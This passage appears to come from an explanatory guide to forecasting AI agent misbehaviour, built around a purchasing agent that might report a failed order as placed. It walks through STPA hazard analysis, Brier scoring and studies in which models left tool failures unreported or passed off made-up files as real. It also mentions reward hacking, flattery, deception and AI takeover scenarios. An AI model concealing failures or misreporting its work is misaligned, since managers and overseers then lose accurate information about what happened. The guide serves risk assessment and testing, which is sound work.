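Gupta and colleagues recommend such observable definitions in *Position*. There is little direct evidence that these definitions improve predictions, and it comes mainly from Dreyfuss and Raux's small experiment with an AI presented as a black box. Restating the scenario also broadens it to include an agent that misreads an error message. The broader scenario suits the manager because the printer paper is missing whatever the cause.

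### Finding what one person missed

The engineer next asks three colleagues to write their own answers before they hear anyone else's. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by 15 security practitioners including Shostack, recommends a team with varied viewpoints and warns against relying on a "Hero Threat Modeler" with a special gift for the work. A colleague from accounts might suggest a threat the engineer hadn't considered, such as the agent ordering everything twice when the website responds slowly.

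They then act the scenario out, with one person as the agent, one as the manager and one as the supplier. This time the manager asks for the confirmation number straight away, and the person playing the agent has to admit the failure or invent a number. Simulated interaction predicted human conflicts much better than solitary thinking did, but here a human is playing an AI, so the exercise probably improves their understanding of the manager more than of the AI.

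All of this starts from someone's idea of what the agent might do. The fifth check starts from the system's parts, as Shostack's method does in software security. Safety engineers in aviation, carmaking and the railways use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. It has four stages:

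1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each controlling action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

The third stage uses the same four prompts for every action. Here they are for the agent's report to the manager.

| How the action can be unsafe | In the purchasing system |
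| --- | --- |
| Nobody takes it | The agent sends no report, and the manager assumes that all is well |
| Taking it causes harm | The agent reports a failed order as placed |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent reports success before the supplier confirms, and the supplier then rejects the order |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops checking after the first confirmation, and nobody hears about a later cancellation |

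The engineer had imagined only the false report. The other three problems leave the manager just as short of paper, even if the agent conceals nothing. The fourth stage can also reveal problems outside the software, such as a manager who ignores warning signs because head office wants the new system to look like a success.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of how an AI company might supervise an agent it doesn't trust. The analysis made explicit several causes of failure that the sketch had left out, some technical and some involving people and business pressures. But the sketch wasn't meant to be complete, and Mylius didn't compare STPA with another method or try it on a company's real system. The best evidence Mylius cites for STPA's value comes from outside AI. Two Google engineers spent five months applying it part-time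 and found defects in the company's services. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use tools. They list the people an agent affects, what each of them values and how each could lose it, then write rules against the losses that matter most. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, and tells colleagues what the appointment is for. Someone imagining how a scheming calendar agent would behave would be unlikely to think of this failure.

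Separate software would enforce the rules, so the agent couldn't ignore them. Doshi and colleagues have shown this only in a mathematical model, where a search found leaks without the rules and none with them. A suitable rule for the purchasing agent is that the order status in the report must come directly from the supplier's system. This would prevent a false status whether the agent was concealing a failure or had misread a message.

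A language model can help write the long lists that STPA produces, but such a tool can go wrong too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and finds, for instance, that a tool might email its report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. A systematic method also doesn't guarantee good coverage. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), how developers should set safety requirements that cover all the people and tools involved is an open issue.

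### From 60% to 26%

To estimate the probability, the engineer first has to define exactly what would count as the scenario happening. They decide it happens if an order fails during the first month and, the first time one does, the agent reports the order as placed and the manager doesn't find out before the delivery date. They then estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and write down what happens if the step doesn't occur.

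| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | What happens otherwise | Overall chance of that outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An order fails | 90% | Every order goes through | 10% |
| The agent can't put it right | 80% | The agent fixes the order | 18% |
| The agent reports it as placed | 60% | The agent reports the failure | 29% |
| The manager doesn't find out in time | 60% | The manager finds out in time | 17% |

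The chance of the whole scenario is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.26

The other 74% is the chance that the plan never gets started or the manager finds out in time. Spelling out these outcomes matters because the engineer had pictured only the bad outcome in any detail. The engineer's original 60% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that an agent whose order had failed would report it as placed, but they had mistaken the chance of that one step for the chance of the whole scenario.

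The new figure is lower but not necessarily better, since it could contain the same errors as Silver's estimate for Trump. The Alignment Forum wiki page *multiple stage fallacy* shows how hard it can be to give a step a high enough probability. Its example is the prediction markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Many people would have called those figures overconfident without seeing the market price.

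The engineer's 60% estimate for the last step should also take the earlier steps into account. If the agent has already sent a false report without setting off any warning, the manager probably doesn't check reports closely.

The answer also depends heavily on how the engineer defines the event. The 26% covers only the first failed order. Suppose five orders fail in the month. For each one, the chance that the agent can't fix it, reports it as placed and isn't caught in time is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29%. If the five cases were independent, the chance of at least one such case would be 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82%. If the agent and the manager behaved identically every time, it would still be 29%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, so an engineer who cares about any hidden failure should define the event as "at least one hidden failure in the month" before estimating anything.

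### Explaining the behaviour and testing it

The engineer believes the agent would conceal a failure from the manager. Alternatively, the agent might fill in the form the way its training rewarded, and the form has no box for a failed order. These explanations predict different results if the company changes the set-up.

| Change | If the agent is concealing failures | If it is just completing the form |
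| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the agent that the manager can see the supplier's messages | False reports become rarer | Little changes |
| Add a box for failed orders | Little changes | False reports become rarer |

Published experiments give some support to each. Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or a file was missing or unhelpful, without giving them any reason to lie. In one set of tasks, the models had to download a document and then do further work, but had no tool for downloading. On average, they didn't report the missing tool 72% of the time, and in 22% of cases they made up a file and passed it off as the real one.

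When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring a particular answer format in file-reading tasks, unreported failures fell in all three models they tested, for example from 88% to 53% in GLM-4.5. This fits the explanation based on the required format. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look complete, and that an agent may treat a short error message as a minor glitch. Neither would require an aim to deceive.

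On the other hand, Xu and colleagues found that models misreported tool results more often when the set-up left gaps in checking, as one would expect if the models were concealing failures. But a model told that nobody checks a detail might conclude that the detail doesn't matter. The company will have to test both changes on its own agent.

The eighth check is to run such tests on the real model. The engineer could stage 100 failed orders, using the real form and the supplier's real error messages, and compare each report with the log. Asking the agent whether it would report a failure isn't enough, because models in the AISI replays described an attack as harmful and then carried it out. Results from other models are also a poor substitute, because models vary widely. In Guo and colleagues' tasks with a broken file reader, the share of failures that went unreported ranged from 28% for GPT-4.1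 to 98% for Kimi-k2.

If the agent misreports about 60 of the 100 staged failures, the estimate of 26% can stand, but if it misreports only five, the estimate drops to about 2%. The company can test a remedy at the same time. An explicit instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced unreported failures in GLM-4.5 from 78% to 30%.

OpenAI has checked how well such tests predict behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, used these rates as forecasts, and later measured the rates in real use the same way. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the real results, and analysed earlier releases after the fact.

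The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. These figures include only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation's forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking that occurred in about 35 cases per 100,000, 21 times the predicted 1.7.

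Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is a reason for the purchasing agent's scenario to reproduce the supplier's slow, confusing website instead of returning a tidy error message every time.

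### Scoring the forecast

A forecast is only worth recording if somebody later compares it with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one forecast it is

(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For a series of forecasts, one takes the average.

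Suppose the month ends without the event happening. The engineer's gut estimate of 60% scores 0.6² = 0.36, and the computed 26% scores 0.26², or about 0.07. If the event had happened, the scores would have been 0.16 and 0.55, and the gut estimate would have looked better. So a single month can't show which method is more accurate.

Over many forecasts, luck matters less. If the true chance of the event is *p*, the average score will tend towards

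*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't reduce the first part, which comes from chance. The second part is zero only if the forecast equals the true chance, so people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is 26%, someone who always says 26% will average about 0.19, compared with about 0.31 for someone who always says 60%. A company that uses the same agent in 40 offices could start to see this difference within a few months.

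A low score doesn't always show skill. Someone who says 1% every time about an event that happens 1% of the time will score about 0.01 on average without knowing anything about individual cases. Forecasters therefore need to compare their scores with those of a simple rule. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's simulation did no better overall than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. It did better mainly where the rate had changed substantially, beating that assumption for 8 of 11 such kinds.

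### Forecasting from the training data

Researchers can also forecast misbehaviour without imagining being the model. In September 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and three colleagues published *Alignment Forecasting*, an attempt to predict how a model will change when a company fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a smaller set of examples. They collected more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Each question asked whether the fine-tuning would make one kind of misbehaviour clearly more common than ordinary harmless training would.

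To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each kind of misbehaviour. They then tested the forecasting method on 426 questions about the five most capable models and on training data the method had never used. This imitates the position of a company that has experience with weaker models and wants to predict how a stronger one will behave.

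Their method uses four measurements:

- α, how often this kind of misbehaviour arose in earlier training runs
- *B*, how strongly the data push a model towards misbehaviour of any kind
- γ, how strongly they push it towards this kind in particular
- *b*, how often the model misbehaves this way before training

A language model reads the training data to produce *B* and γ. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then combines all four:

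ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40*B* − 0.50γ − 0.19*b*

Here *P* is the forecast probability, and each measurement is in standard deviations above or below the average. If all four are average, *P* is about 12%. If *B* and γ are each one standard deviation above average, it rises to about 48%. *B* and γ nearly always rise together, and the method works just as well without γ, so the minus sign before γ doesn't mean that pushing a model towards flattery makes it flatter less.

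The main measure of accuracy is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour arose than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecaster | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The model itself, predicting the effect of its own training | 0.45 |
| The best of 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.65 |
| How often this kind of misbehaviour arose before, used alone | 0.71 |
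| Leading models shown how weaker models reacted to the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| The four measurements combined | 0.80 |

The models in the top row were predicting themselves, so they didn't have to imagine being in another's place, but they still did no better than guessing. This was a hard test of self-knowledge because they had to predict how training would change them. They were also weaker than those in the second row, which may explain part of the result.

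The combined method had a Brier score of 0.134. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, and someone who knew that the misbehaviour arose in 22% of the test cases could score about 0.173 by always predicting 22%. The method is clearly better than both rules, though not by a wide margin over the second. Part of the gain comes from reading the training data, since past rates of flattery, for example, can't show which of two datasets is more likely to produce it.

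Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not match what a model does in a long task. Most of their training sets had about 1,000 examples. Three of their method's four measurements are the same whichever model the company trains, so the method is better at identifying risky data than risky models. When the researchers used it to remove suspect examples, models usually gave fewer bad multiple-choice answers, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

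If the company plans to fine-tune its purchasing agent on old reports by human buyers, the engineer can apply the same idea by reading those reports first. If the buyers recorded a large share of their failed orders as placed, that would be a reason to raise the 60% for that step, whatever the engineer would have done in the agent's position.

### Cost, rare disasters and events that happen once

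Applying all nine checks to every idea would leave an engineer little time for other work, but they don't have to finish the list. Writing down the assumptions takes a few minutes, and in the purchasing example that step alone led to a fix, an email from the supplier to the manager. If a fix takes little effort, the company can make it without knowing whether the probability is 60% or 26%. Mylius similarly argues that a company using STPA can start with the losses it most wants to avoid and reuse much of the analysis for later systems.

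A more serious objection is that the checks may lead people to drop rare but grave threats. Someone who carefully multiplies the probabilities might give a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, and a busy company might then forget about it. In *Position*, Gupta and colleagues accept that early evidence can justify monitoring. They also discuss the related worry that demands for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

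Companies can avoid this mistake by separating the decision to investigate from the estimate of probability. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* draws a similar line in software security, where threat modelling covers what can go wrong and risk management covers how likely and how damaging it is. The probability still matters to the decision, but only as one of several factors. Investigating is worthwhile if

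*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the threat, *r* is the chance that investigating would prevent it, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of investigating. Suppose that a hidden failed order would cost the company $2,000 and that investigating has an even chance of preventing it. With *p* at 26%, it is worth spending up to $260. A threat with a 0.1% chance and a loss of $1 billion would justify spending $10,000 even if the investigation had only a 1% chance of preventing it. A low probability is therefore not enough reason to drop a threat.

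This rule is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify any expense by imagining a large enough loss, and a vivid story can exaggerate the size of a loss as easily as its probability. A company can limit the damage by spending in stages, starting with the cheapest observation that could change its mind.

People can score a forecast of an event that happens at most once, such as an AI takeover, but that one result will hardly show who judged the risk better. If there is no takeover by 2040, a person who said 10% will have a better Brier score than one who said 40%, whichever estimate was more reasonable. People can also score forecasts of the steps that a takeover scenario requires, such as whether a new model will misreport its work in tests, or whether a company's monitoring will catch sabotage that a red team has planted. A good record on these questions is some reason to trust a forecaster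 about those steps, but it is much weaker evidence about steps that have never happened, or about how likely all the steps are to happen together.
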